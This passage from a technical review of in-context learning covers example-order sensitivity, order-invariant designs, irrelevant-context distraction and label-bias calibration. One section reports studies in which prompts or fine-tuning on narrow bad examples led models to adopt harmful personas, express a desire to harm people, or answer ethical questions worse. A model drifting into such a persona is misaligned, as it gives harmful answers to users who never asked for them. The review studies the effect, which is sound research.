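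Chung and colleagues conclude that a model learns from worked solutions in sequence, so each one affects what the model learns from the next. That would explain the growth, but prompt length could also contribute. Their geometry solutions can be about 30 times as long as an example from a banking task, so 128 of them make a far longer prompt. Five orders are also few for estimating a standard deviation, although a second sample of examples showed the same trends.

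With more examples, a model can become better on average and also more dependent on their order. Qwen3-14B solved 66.2% of the geometry problems with 16 examples and 73.1% with 128, even though the variance grew.

Models can also hold on to early examples for too long, which is the opposite of recency bias. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) to predict numbers from examples of a function, then tested them on prompts that switched functions partway through. The more linear examples came before the switch, the worse the models predicted the quadratic function that followed. More quadratic examples reduced the error, but each one helped less than the last. No training prompt had contained a switch, so during training the order of examples carried no information and old examples deserved as much weight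 as new ones.

### Testing models for exchangeability

Falck and colleagues tested models with a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Suppose a reader has seen n examples. The reader can predict the next one directly, or first make up a few more examples from its own predictions and then predict the one after those. On average, both routes should give the same result, because made-up examples contain no new evidence:

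P(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = P(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

For example, suppose two of three customers were pleased and the reader began by treating every satisfaction rate as equally likely. The probability that the next customer is pleased is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.6. Inventing a pleased fourth customer raises the prediction to 0.67, and inventing an unhappy one lowers it to 0.50. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50, which is 0.6 again.

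Falck and colleagues gave models 50 zeros and ones from a biased coin and had them continue the series many times. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reader over 25 digits, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures from that range were more frequent over 100 digits. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a series of short patient descriptions that recorded a symptom and a disease.

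A model that fails this test can't be treating the examples as exchangeable, although the predictions of one that passes might still depend on order in some other way. Order dependence becomes a practical danger when someone uses a model to fill in missing data. In a clinical trial, the prediction for patient 51 could depend on whether the model generated patient 100's data before or after patient 51's.

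Very small errors can make a model fail over a long series. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model has a small chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it does so at least once grows quickly. At 1% per step, it reaches 63% after 100 steps. They used short series for this reason, and they looked for departures larger than an approximate method should produce.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models aren't exact Bayesian predictors and measure how far they fall short. They express prediction error in bits, on a scale where predicting a fair coin gives an error of one bit per toss. After 256 zeros and ones, the error of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits per symbol higher than that of an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the error of the 14-billion-parameter version was 0.011 bits higher. Differences this small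 hardly matter to someone who wants good predictions on average, but a single query can still get a different label when the examples are reordered. Long sequences of zeros and ones are also much simpler than most prompts.

### Searching for a good order

A developer who can't stop the order of examples from affecting a model's output can look for an order that works. Four examples have only 24 possible orders, but eight have 40,320, and a search can test only a small share of those.

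Lu and colleagues wanted a search that needed no extra labelled data. They had the model write new inputs in the style of the examples, then classified these inputs using each candidate order. GlobalE, one of their two scores, is the entropy of the resulting labels:

GlobalE = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of inputs that receive label v. The score is zero if every input gets the same label and highest if the labels are evenly spread, so it filters out the orders with the symptom described above. Their other score, LocalE, rejects orders that make the model overconfident about individual inputs. The search improved accuracy by 13% in relative terms over eleven tasks. GlobalE has an obvious weakness, since it favours an even spread even when most of the real queries belong to one class.

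The advantage has not carried over well to newer models. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, compared search methods on five classification tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. With four examples, prompts chosen by GlobalE averaged 71.2%, the same as a baseline with no search. Their own method gives each example a score and builds an order one place at a time, choosing each example from those remaining with probability

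exp(scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(scoreⱼ)

One method tests a batch of example orders on labelled data, adjusts the scores to favour the best ones and repeats. With 32 examples, one version averaged 76.9%, compared with 74.3% for the baseline.

With enough labelled data, trial and error can also find a good order. Li, Wang and colleagues tried random orders on separate labelled questions and kept the best. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the best order chosen with hindsight. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

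Chung and colleagues order the examples by their content. They represent each worked solution as a point in space, with similar solutions close together, and choose an order that passes through the points with few sharp turns. This raised accuracy by up to 5.42 percentage points on a mathematics task with 64 examples, which supports the idea that a good teaching order helps a model.

Searching for a good order of examples improves the average answer but doesn't make the model less sensitive to order. The chosen order suits one model and one task, so the developer has to search again when either changes.

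### Why a transformer reads order

One-directional attention, which limits each position to the text on its left, is one of two parts of a transformer that make it sensitive to order. *Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) compares its effect to training a model on one example at a time, where each example changes the model before it is trained on the next.

The other part is position encoding, which gives the model each token's position. Attention alone would not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". In many current models, the attention between two tokens depends on their content and the distance between them.

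An ordinary language model can remain sensitive to order even without position encoding. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) explains that earlier work proved one-directional attention alone lets a model reconstruct the full order of its input. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the number of tokens it attends to indicates its position.

Chlon and colleagues found that position encoding causes much of the order effect in Qwen2.5-7B. They restarted the position numbers at each example, which kept word order within examples but removed the order of the examples from the encoding. When the model predicted zeros and ones, this reduced the variance due to order by a factor of 21. The remaining variance may come from one-directional attention, which they left in place.

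### Designs that remove the dependence

The simplest method needs no change to the model. A developer runs the prompt in several orders and averages the probabilities. Chlon and colleagues show that, for examples whose order carries no information,

average loss from a single order = loss from the averaged prediction + J

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and J is never negative. If one order gives the correct label 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the average loss is 0.308. The averaged prediction of 0.75 has a loss of 0.288, so J is 0.020. The more the orders disagree, the larger the gain.

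In practice, averaging predictions over different example orders can improve accuracy only slightly. On 1,200 exam questions, averaging over 16 orders raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 69.9% to 70.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order tested. Averaging over 16 orders also takes 16 times as much computation, and exact invariance for eight examples would require averaging over all 40,320 possible orders.

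Another option is to choose examples that work well in any order. Schoch and Ji (2025) tried this in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*. The chosen examples were robust to reordering, but they gave worse results than examples picked at random.

Batch-ICL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes how the model processes the examples. It has three steps:

1. The model reads the query several times, each time with just one of the examples.
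2. At a chosen layer, the method averages the internal states that these runs produce at the end of the query.
3. The model reads the query without examples, and the average replaces its own state at that layer.

Batch-ICL averages the effects of the examples, so their order doesn't change the result. With two sizes of Llama 2 and five classification tasks, it raised average accuracy in all ten combinations, by 0.6 to 26.4 percentage points. Several of the scores it improved on were close to chance or below it, which left plenty of room for improvement. It was also faster, taking 513 seconds on a news task that took 697 seconds with ordinary prompts. However, the developer needs labelled data to choose the layer at which to apply the average.

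The main drawback of Batch-ICL is that the model never sees two examples together. Earlier, two reviews that looked mislabelled turned out to share a pattern, because the user was rating only the food. A model that reads each review alone can't detect that pattern. Batch-ICL may also handle invented labels less well, since the lookup that Gao and Gao traced works poorly until a label has repeated. Zhang and colleagues partly restore the interaction between examples by repeating the averaging over more than one layer, which improved results further.

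Fang et al. (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, identify this loss as one reason many order-invariant methods do worse than ordinary prompts. They argue that a good design must let the examples inform one another, which they call context interdependence, and must prevent information about answers from leaking to where the model could use it as a shortcut. Their design, InvICL, aims to do both. On most of the datasets they tested, it outperformed earlier methods, including those that depend on order.

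Set-LLM, from Egressy and Stühmer, builds invariance to order into the model. The developer marks which parts of the prompt form an unordered set, and Set-LLM replaces the usual position numbers and one-directional attention. Each item in the set starts from the same position number, so none comes first. With the new numbering alone, the model could not distinguish a prompt that calls Paris great and London awful from one that says the reverse, because both contain the same words at the same positions. Set-LLM also prevents the words of one item from attending to the words of another, which preserves the information about which opinion belongs to which city.

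Egressy and Stühmer prove that the result is exactly invariant to order, but an existing model needs further training before it can work this way. In their tests, the training took one to four hours on one processor for each model and dataset. The model also has to use higher numerical precision, because rounding errors would otherwise bring back small differences. They tested the design only on the options in multiple-choice questions, so their tests don't show how well it would handle demonstrations.

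Some designs change only the position codes. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, gave every example the same codes and found that this helped small models when the test data differed from the training data. *PICASO* (2025) combines separate texts so that their order does not affect the result. It is designed for state space models, which are an alternative to transformers and condense what they have read into a running summary.

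All these methods except averaging and choosing robust examples need access to the inside of the model. People who use a commercial assistant through its ordinary interface don't have that access.

### What a model blind to order would lose

Chlon and colleagues also restarted the position numbers in a task where the first example had a special role, so its position mattered. This lowered the probability that the model typically gave the correct answer from about 88% to about 52%. In the task with zeros and ones, where order meant nothing, the same change lowered it only from 54% to 53%.

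Ignoring the order of examples would hurt a model's performance to different degrees in the four hard cases. On the shuffled spreadsheet, the model would lose nothing and would avoid recency bias. It could also handle the dated complaints if it used the dates, and it might then do better than a model influenced by the position of the lines.

Making a model ignore the order of examples would lose some of the benefit of easy-to-hard teaching, including the gain that Chung and colleagues got from a smooth sequence. A design that kept the examples apart would also prevent the model from using an easy solution to understand a harder one.

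Ignoring order loses the most information when the examples include corrections. If "actually, do it like this" stays attached to its example, the model can still identify that example as overriding the others. After a second correction, it could no longer identify the latest one, and it could not detect a correction made without comment. In the switching example, "A, A, B, B" and "B, B, A, A" would be identical to the model, so it could do no better than 50% on either, while a reader who saw the order would identify the current rule 83% of the time.

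Set-LLM avoids part of this problem because only the items that a developer marks as a set lose their order. A developer could mark the rows of a spreadsheet and leave the conversation around them in sequence. But someone has to decide in advance which examples belong in the set, and a user who adds another example to a chat doesn't mark it. In that case, the assistant has to see the order and judge from the rest of the text whether the order means anything.

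## Irrelevant examples and other irrelevant context

Adding the sum "17 + 5: 22" between two of the restaurant reviews should not change the model's answer. Other additions are harder to classify, because text that looks irrelevant can still show what the user wants.

### When added text is irrelevant

Let G(p) be the set of good answers to a prompt p. A piece of text t is irrelevant to the prompt if adding it leaves this set unchanged:

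G(p + t) = G(p)

The topic of a piece of context doesn't reliably show whether it is irrelevant in this sense. For example, a note about the restaurant's opening hours can't change the label of a review, even though it is on topic. A labelled film review is off topic, but it may show whether the user counts a mixed opinion as positive.

The sum is clearly irrelevant, because "positive" is an equally good label for the fifth review with or without it. The sum would become relevant only if the query changed, for instance to "19 + 4".

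An example from another task can matter if it shares a format with the query. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its top continuations included "love" and "football". When they first told it that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the top continuations included "Spanish". The fact about Russia is relevant here because it shows that the user wants the name of a language. It is no evidence about Argentina, so it would be irrelevant if the user had asked plainly for Argentina's main language. Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in every model except one instruction-tuned model.

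An example can also be relevant to one part of an answer and irrelevant to another. Suppose a user shows an assistant a breezy reply to a party invitation and then asks for a summary of a lease. The reply doesn't affect the rent or the notice period, but it may show that the user likes an informal tone, which would make a breezier summary better. A fair test would therefore require the facts to stay the same and allow the tone to change.

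### Looking for the point of an addition

People rarely include something in a message for no reason, so it is reasonable to look for one. If someone asks for a restaurant recommendation and mentions that their car is at the garage, they probably want somewhere close. A model that ignored every detail not obviously linked to the question would miss the hint.

This argument justifies looking for a reason the text was included, but not inventing one, because the user may have pasted it by accident. The argument is also much weaker when nobody chose the text. For example, an agent that fixes software reads long logs and search results, and most of their content has nothing to do with the bug.

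School mathematics is a good test of the argument, because pupils learn to expect that every number in a problem matters. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 fairly easy word problems and wrote many versions of each, adding one irrelevant sentence to every version. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares the age of Claire's father with Jessica's, which doesn't change the answer that Jessica is 24.

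Given one worked example, an OpenAI model of the time solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its macro accuracy, which Shi and colleagues define as the share of problems for which a model solves every version tested, was only 6%. This measure is strict because they tested about 40 versions of each problem. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each version would score only about 45%.

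Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8% when the prompt told the model it could ignore irrelevant information. Perhaps the model had assumed, as a pupil might, that every sentence mattered. But most of the errors remained, and 24 is the only correct answer under any reading of the sentence about the father. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that irrelevant text still affected both the steps that models chose and their arithmetic. Training with strong distractors made models more accurate, even on problems unlike those they were trained on.

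### Meaningless words before a question

An irrelevant sentence about someone's father might mislead a reader who tries to work out why it is there. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used meaningless text instead. They put 10,000 tokens of randomly generated strings, such as "nwz" and "grfogdm", in a separate message before each question.

The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions), and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Zhang and colleagues used up to 500 questions from each. They tested eight models, six with reasoning turned off and two at their lowest reasoning setting. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice after each of ten different texts.

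For question i, let aᵢ be the share of correct answers without the meaningless words and bᵢ the share with them. The change is dᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ. The paper's two measures are

instability = average of |dᵢ| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = −(average of dᵢ over the tenth of questions with the largest losses)

Suppose a test has ten questions. The added text lowers a model's accuracy on the first from 90% to 40%, raises it on the second from 30% to 80%, and has no effect on the other eight. Average accuracy stays the same because the loss and the gain cancel. But instability is (50 + 50) / 10, or 10 percentage points, and worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

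Unlike the flip rate, instability doesn't count a change from one wrong answer to another. It can also miss changes in accuracy, because bᵢ is an average over ten texts. If five texts help with a question and the other five hurt by the same amount, dᵢ is zero. Instability therefore measures the average effect of adding meaningless text and may understate the effect of a particular text.

Chance inflates instability, as it does the flip rate. If a model gets a question right half of the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 12.5 points on average. Selecting the worst tenth of questions inflates instability further, since it favours questions on which the model was merely unlucky. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew answers at random from those given without added text, and treated some of them as if they had followed the meaningless words.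 They calculated both measures for 1,000 of these simulated experiments and subtracted the averages from the real results. On GPQA, for example, GPT-5.5 had a raw instability of 9.5 points, of which an estimated 4.6 were due to chance, leaving 4.9.

The table gives the corrected results for GPQA in percentage points.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
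| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but its accuracy on its worst tenth of GPQA questions fell by 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3 had the largest such loss in the study, 53.2 points on its worst tenth, while its average fell by only 3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability, 13.6 points, but its average accuracy also rose by 8.5 points, so it is a poor example of change that the average hides.

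The correction for chance must have removed too much for gpt-oss-120b. The table gives the model an instability of 1.2 and an average change of −2.1, but an average of absolute changes can't be smaller than the size of the average change. Zhang and colleagues also measured the worst-tail losses by using half of the answers to select the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss. The losses were still 61.7 points for Mistral Large 3 and 15.6 for GPT-5.5, so they are not just a result of selecting unlucky questions.

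Some of the changes involved very easy questions. GPT-5.4 worked out 22 / 2 + 9 correctly without the meaningless words, but with them it added 11 and 9 to get 19. The words helped on another question, which asked for a vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 chose E when they came before the question, but without them it chose Z, which isn't a vowel.

The questions alone are not enough to predict which ones are at risk. Between pairs of models, the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.00. Chance can't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly consistent between the two halves of its answers. Changes tended to be larger on questions a model was already unsure about, but its uncertainty did not predict whether they would be for better or worse.

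### Unrelated questions, longer texts and more reasoning

In the condition closest to irrelevant demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues used a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. They tested this on GPT-5.4 and, with shorter texts, on a small open model. On both benchmarks, the unrelated questions and answers caused more instability in GPT-5.4 than meaningless words, random tokens or web pages did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier questions had more influence because they looked so much like the new one.

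Nothing in the earlier questions could change which answer was correct. A user could argue that the earlier answers were still relevant because they showed how long an answer should be, but the prompt already asked for an answer with a brief explanation. The unrelated questions were not the most harmful text by every measure, since the meaningless words did the most harm on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions.

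Even ten tokens of meaningless words had a noticeable effect. As the text grew from 10 to 10,000 tokens, the losses on GPT-5.4's worst questions kept increasing, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100 tokens. The affected questions also changed with the length of the text. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A developer who tests a prompt with a short irrelevant text therefore learns little about which questions a long one will affect.

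Reasoning before answering helps considerably. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step on MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, even a low reasoning setting greatly reduced both measures, but going from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses further. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 made almost no new calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

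Training can make the problem worse while improving average accuracy. On an older version of the academic test, instruction tuning raised the score of the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised the model's worst-tail degradation from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

### Correct examples that mislead

A correct demonstration of the right task is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than meaningless text, even if it is a poor guide to the query. Qiu and colleagues compared the two kinds of distraction using 32 demonstrations of sentiment classification. In one version, they reversed the meaning of each sentence and updated its label to match, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence that called a film wonderful. In the other, they replaced the sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". The queries were ordinary sentences in both versions.

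The table gives the percentage of queries that each model classified correctly when all 32 demonstrations were of the same kind.

| Model | Original sentences | Reversed, with correct labels | Neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4, 2 billion weights | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

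Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% with no demonstrations, so adding the reversed sentences made it much less accurate. The neutral facts did not affect the newer models. These models got every answer right, so their averages can't mask answers that flipped in opposite directions. This fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that changes are larger where a model is unsure, since sentiment is easy for these models and the benchmark questions are not.

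The reversed sentences were relevant when the queries were reversed too. In that test by Qiu and colleagues, reversed demonstrations raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B from 37.3% to 99.2%. Most of the other models also improved, though the smallest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models got worse. A user who gives 32 examples with "I can't say" may well expect more sentences like them. But if the query is "I can say this is a beautiful place", it clearly contains no "can't", so those examples are no reason to call it negative.

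Irrelevant details in a worked example can raise or lower a model's accuracy. When Shi and colleagues used a worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence and a solution that ignored it, accuracy on problems with distractions rose from 72.4% to 76.8%, presumably because the example showed the model how to handle them. But when Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to 16 worked examples, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the harder mathematics problems fell from 50.5% to 28.2%. The two larger Llama 2 models did not get worse on those problems, so the harm may depend on whether a model can recognise that the solutions don't use the extra numbers.

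### From narrow examples to general conduct

Research in 2025 found that bad examples from a narrow domain in a prompt can change a model's conduct on unrelated questions. Innocuous examples can do this too. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes prompts made of nonsensical questions, each paired with one of two possible answers. Models inferred from the pattern of answers what kind of persona (the character a model presents in its replies) had given them, and this changed their own answers to questions about safety. The questions were the same for every persona, so only the pattern of answers could have conveyed the difference.

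*In-Context Learning Alone Can Induce Weird Generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with prompts containing harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as first-person answers. Given enough of these facts, models identified themselves as Hitler and gave worse answers to unrelated ethical questions. Lists of facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had almost no effect on the persona. One of the researchers calls the effect largely role-play, because the models detect that the user seems to want a character and try to infer which one.

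If the models treat the examples as a request to play a part, that is a reasonable reading, and the examples are not irrelevant. But such a request has limits. A teacher might give a few sample wrong answers to a medical quiz, ask for more, and later ask about the safe dose of a painkiller. The assistant should give wrong answers for the quiz and a correct one about the painkiller. A change of persona can affect every later answer in the conversation, whereas a wrong label affects one review. The change is also harder to notice, because nothing connects the later questions to the examples.

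To explain this kind of spread, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that further training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. A bad answer is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Their main evidence is that models fine-tuned to write insecure code expressed a desire to harm people, but the effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. By analogy, the teacher's stated reason for wanting wrong answers should limit the spread, although a training experiment can't establish this for prompts.

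Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation for fine-tuning. They trained models on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, and found that the less similar a question was to the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance from the training data and harm was −0.73. They found no such decline when they used a prompt to give the model an evil persona, so their training result gives little reason to expect that an assistant shown bad examples in a prompt would be fairly safe on questions very different from those examples.

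Ordinary conversations can shift a model's persona without any planted examples. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models drifted from their usual persona in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, but only slightly when helping with coding or writing. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some models during coding sessions, perhaps because those sessions were much longer. Automatically condensing the conversation history did not reliably remove the drift, but a single reminder largely restored the intended manner in all 23 models tested.

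## Correcting label bias without retraining

If a prompt biases a model towards the label "positive", a developer can estimate the size of the bias and remove it from the label probabilities without changing the model. This is output calibration, though many papers just call it "calibration", a word they also use for confidence calibration.

### Where label bias comes from

Zhao and colleagues found that much of GPT-3's instability came from its bias towards frequent labels, recent labels and common words. When one negative film review followed three positive ones, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half of them were. In a task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

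These preferences tend to shift all the scores in one direction without changing their ranking much. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 often gave "positive" a high probability even when the review was negative. It would have been right 94% of the time if the threshold for choosing "positive" had been 0.68 instead of 0.5. Such a threshold is hard to find without a set of labelled reviews.

### Contextual calibration

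Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by replacing the query with content-free text, such as "N/A". This text is neither praise nor complaint, so any preference the model shows for one label must come from the prompt or the model itself.

Suppose the restaurant prompt gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Contextual calibration divides each probability for the review by the matching one for "N/A":

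positive: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857

negative: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333

Dividing both results by their sum, 2.190, gives 0.39 for "positive" and 0.61 for "negative", so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

Bayes' rule explains the division. If the model's preference without the review acts as a prior, the prior odds of "positive" are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. With the review, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, so the review is evidence against "positive". Dividing out the prior gives the answer a reader would reach by starting at 50–50 and then reading the review.

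With four demonstrations, the method raised accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9% for the largest GPT-3 model, and on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9% for a small one. The largest model already scored 93.6% on the film reviews and gained less than a point. Accuracy fell slightly in a few tests.

The choice of empty text affects how much calibration helps. With one demonstration, the small model scored 66.5% on film reviews without calibration, 69.1% when calibrated with "the" as the empty text and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities for "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string.

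### Estimating the bias from the task's own text

Later methods mostly kept this approach and changed the estimate. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) puts several of them in one formula. A method predicts "positive" if

ln(P(positive | x) / P(negative | x)) > c

and the methods differ only in how they choose the reference point c. For contextual calibration, c is the value that the empty text receives, 0.85 in the restaurant example.

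"N/A" is a poor reference point when the vocabulary of a task favours one label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J random English words in a hate-speech task, and its predictions favoured neither label. When they drew the random words from the tweets in the dataset, the model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes were almost equally common. Their method, domain-context calibration, builds 20 nonsense texts from such words, each as long as an average query. Fifty unlabelled texts supply enough words for this. The model's average label probabilities over the nonsense texts then serve as the reference point.

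With eight demonstrations, GPT-3's macro-F1 on three sets of tweets was 47.4 without calibration, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with the domain version. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. Without demonstrations, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9, while the domain version raised it to 65.9.

Both methods can fail when a query has two parts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) includes a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model tends to say yes because the two strings match, so the input is not neutral. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9% on this task, and domain-context calibration lowered it to 65.6%.

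Batch calibration uses real, unlabelled queries instead of artificial inputs. It averages each label's log probability over a batch of queries and subtracts that average from the label's score on each query. About ten queries are enough for a good estimate, and a developer can keep updating it as more arrive. On the question task, accuracy rose slightly to 82.5%. Over 13 tasks, average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger PaLM 2-L.

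Labels with several words cause another problem, because early methods scored only the first token. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes calibrating the probability of the whole label.

### A preference for option A

In multiple-choice questions, a model may prefer a letter or a position whatever the option contains. A developer can measure this directly by moving the options. Suppose a model gives option A 0.8 when A is Paris and B is Rome, but only 0.4 when the two cities change places. If its odds are the product of a preference for the letter and a preference for the city, then

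letter × city = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

letter / city = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67

Multiplying the two equations gives the square of the letter preference, so the preference itself is about 1.63 to 1 in favour of A. The preference for Paris is 2.45 to 1, a probability of 71%.

A method called PriDe works on this principle. Sadrieh (2026) explains in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that it estimates the preference from a few questions with reordered options and then removes it from the rest, so most questions need only one call to the model. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies PriDe and contextual calibration to rating scales by running each scale in its natural and reversed order. Contextual calibration needs a separate "N/A" call for each order because the bias may differ between them.

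### When every query has its own demonstrations

Many systems now retrieve a new set of demonstrations for each query, so the bias changes from one query to the next. Estimating it for every query takes a lot of computation, and an average over all queries only approximates the bias for each one.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) estimates the bias from the probabilities a model already assigns to each demonstration's label just before reading it. The surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. In tests on four datasets, the more surprising a demonstration's label was, the further it moved the model towards that label on later inputs. The models also leaned slightly away from the most recent label, whereas GPT-3 leaned towards it. This fits the brake heads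 that Gao and Gao found.

A small network, trained on labelled examples, turns the series of surprises into a correction for each label. With three retrieved demonstrations, it raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 74.1% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.4% to 81.0% for the 7B version. Batch calibration with a single estimate for all queries reached 76.5% and 78.8% without labelled data, so the network gains about two more points but needs labelled examples to do so.

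Estimating the bias separately for each query sometimes lowered scores. On spam comments from YouTube, the smaller model scored 86.5% without calibration, 78.8% with contextual calibration for each query and 77.0% with batch calibration for each query. The demonstrations were the labelled comments that shared the most words with the query. If most of them were spam, the query probably was too, and a correction fitted to that prompt would tend to remove that evidence along with the bias. Tan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

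*RBCorr* (2026) reports a correction for label bias, estimated from sets of 100 examples. The correction reduced bias for every model and dataset tested without lowering accuracy, and it helped smaller models most.

### Averaging over several orders

Averaging the label probabilities over several orders of the demonstrations also corrects some label bias. With four demonstrations, four orders are enough to put each one last once, which balances the simplest form of recency bias. Averaging can't remove a preference for a common word or for the majority label, because these preferences are much the same in every order.

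Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, tested whether averaging also makes confidence more accurate. They measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the error over eight tasks was 25.7 percentage points. Averaging over five example orders reduced it to 21.4 but took five times as much computation. The error rose to 27.8 with a method that estimates the prompt's bias by predicting each demonstration from the others and then removes that bias.

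CalibFormer treats the demonstrations as a small test with known answers. As the language model reads the prompt, CalibFormer records how confident the model is about each demonstration's label and whether the model is right. A network with about 600,000 weights then estimates the chance that the answer to the query is correct. This reduced the error to 7.2 points for Phi-4-mini, and from 12.2 to 4.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The developer doesn't have to retrain the network for a new model or task.

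However, CalibFormer never changes the answer, because it rescales the model's scores by a single positive factor, which keeps the same label most probable. A model that wrongly labels most reviews "positive" would still do so, but with suitably low confidence, which is useful if a person checks the doubtful cases.

### Stopping before the last layers

Wrong demonstrations can teach a model a wrong rule, as well as shift all its scores towards one label. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) limits this harm by letting a model answer before it has run all its layers. Earlier work found that wrong demonstrations do most of their damage in the later layers, and Jiao and colleagues also found in their experiments that a preference for an answer emerges late.

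Their method has three steps:

1. After each layer in the second half of the model, a program reads off the label probabilities.
2. If the highest one reaches a threshold λ, the program returns that label and skips the remaining layers.
3. If no layer reaches the threshold, the program discards the demonstrations and returns the answer that the model gives without them.

The developer sets λ with labelled examples, some with correct demonstrations and some with wrong ones, so that

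average(error with demonstrations − error without them) ≤ ε

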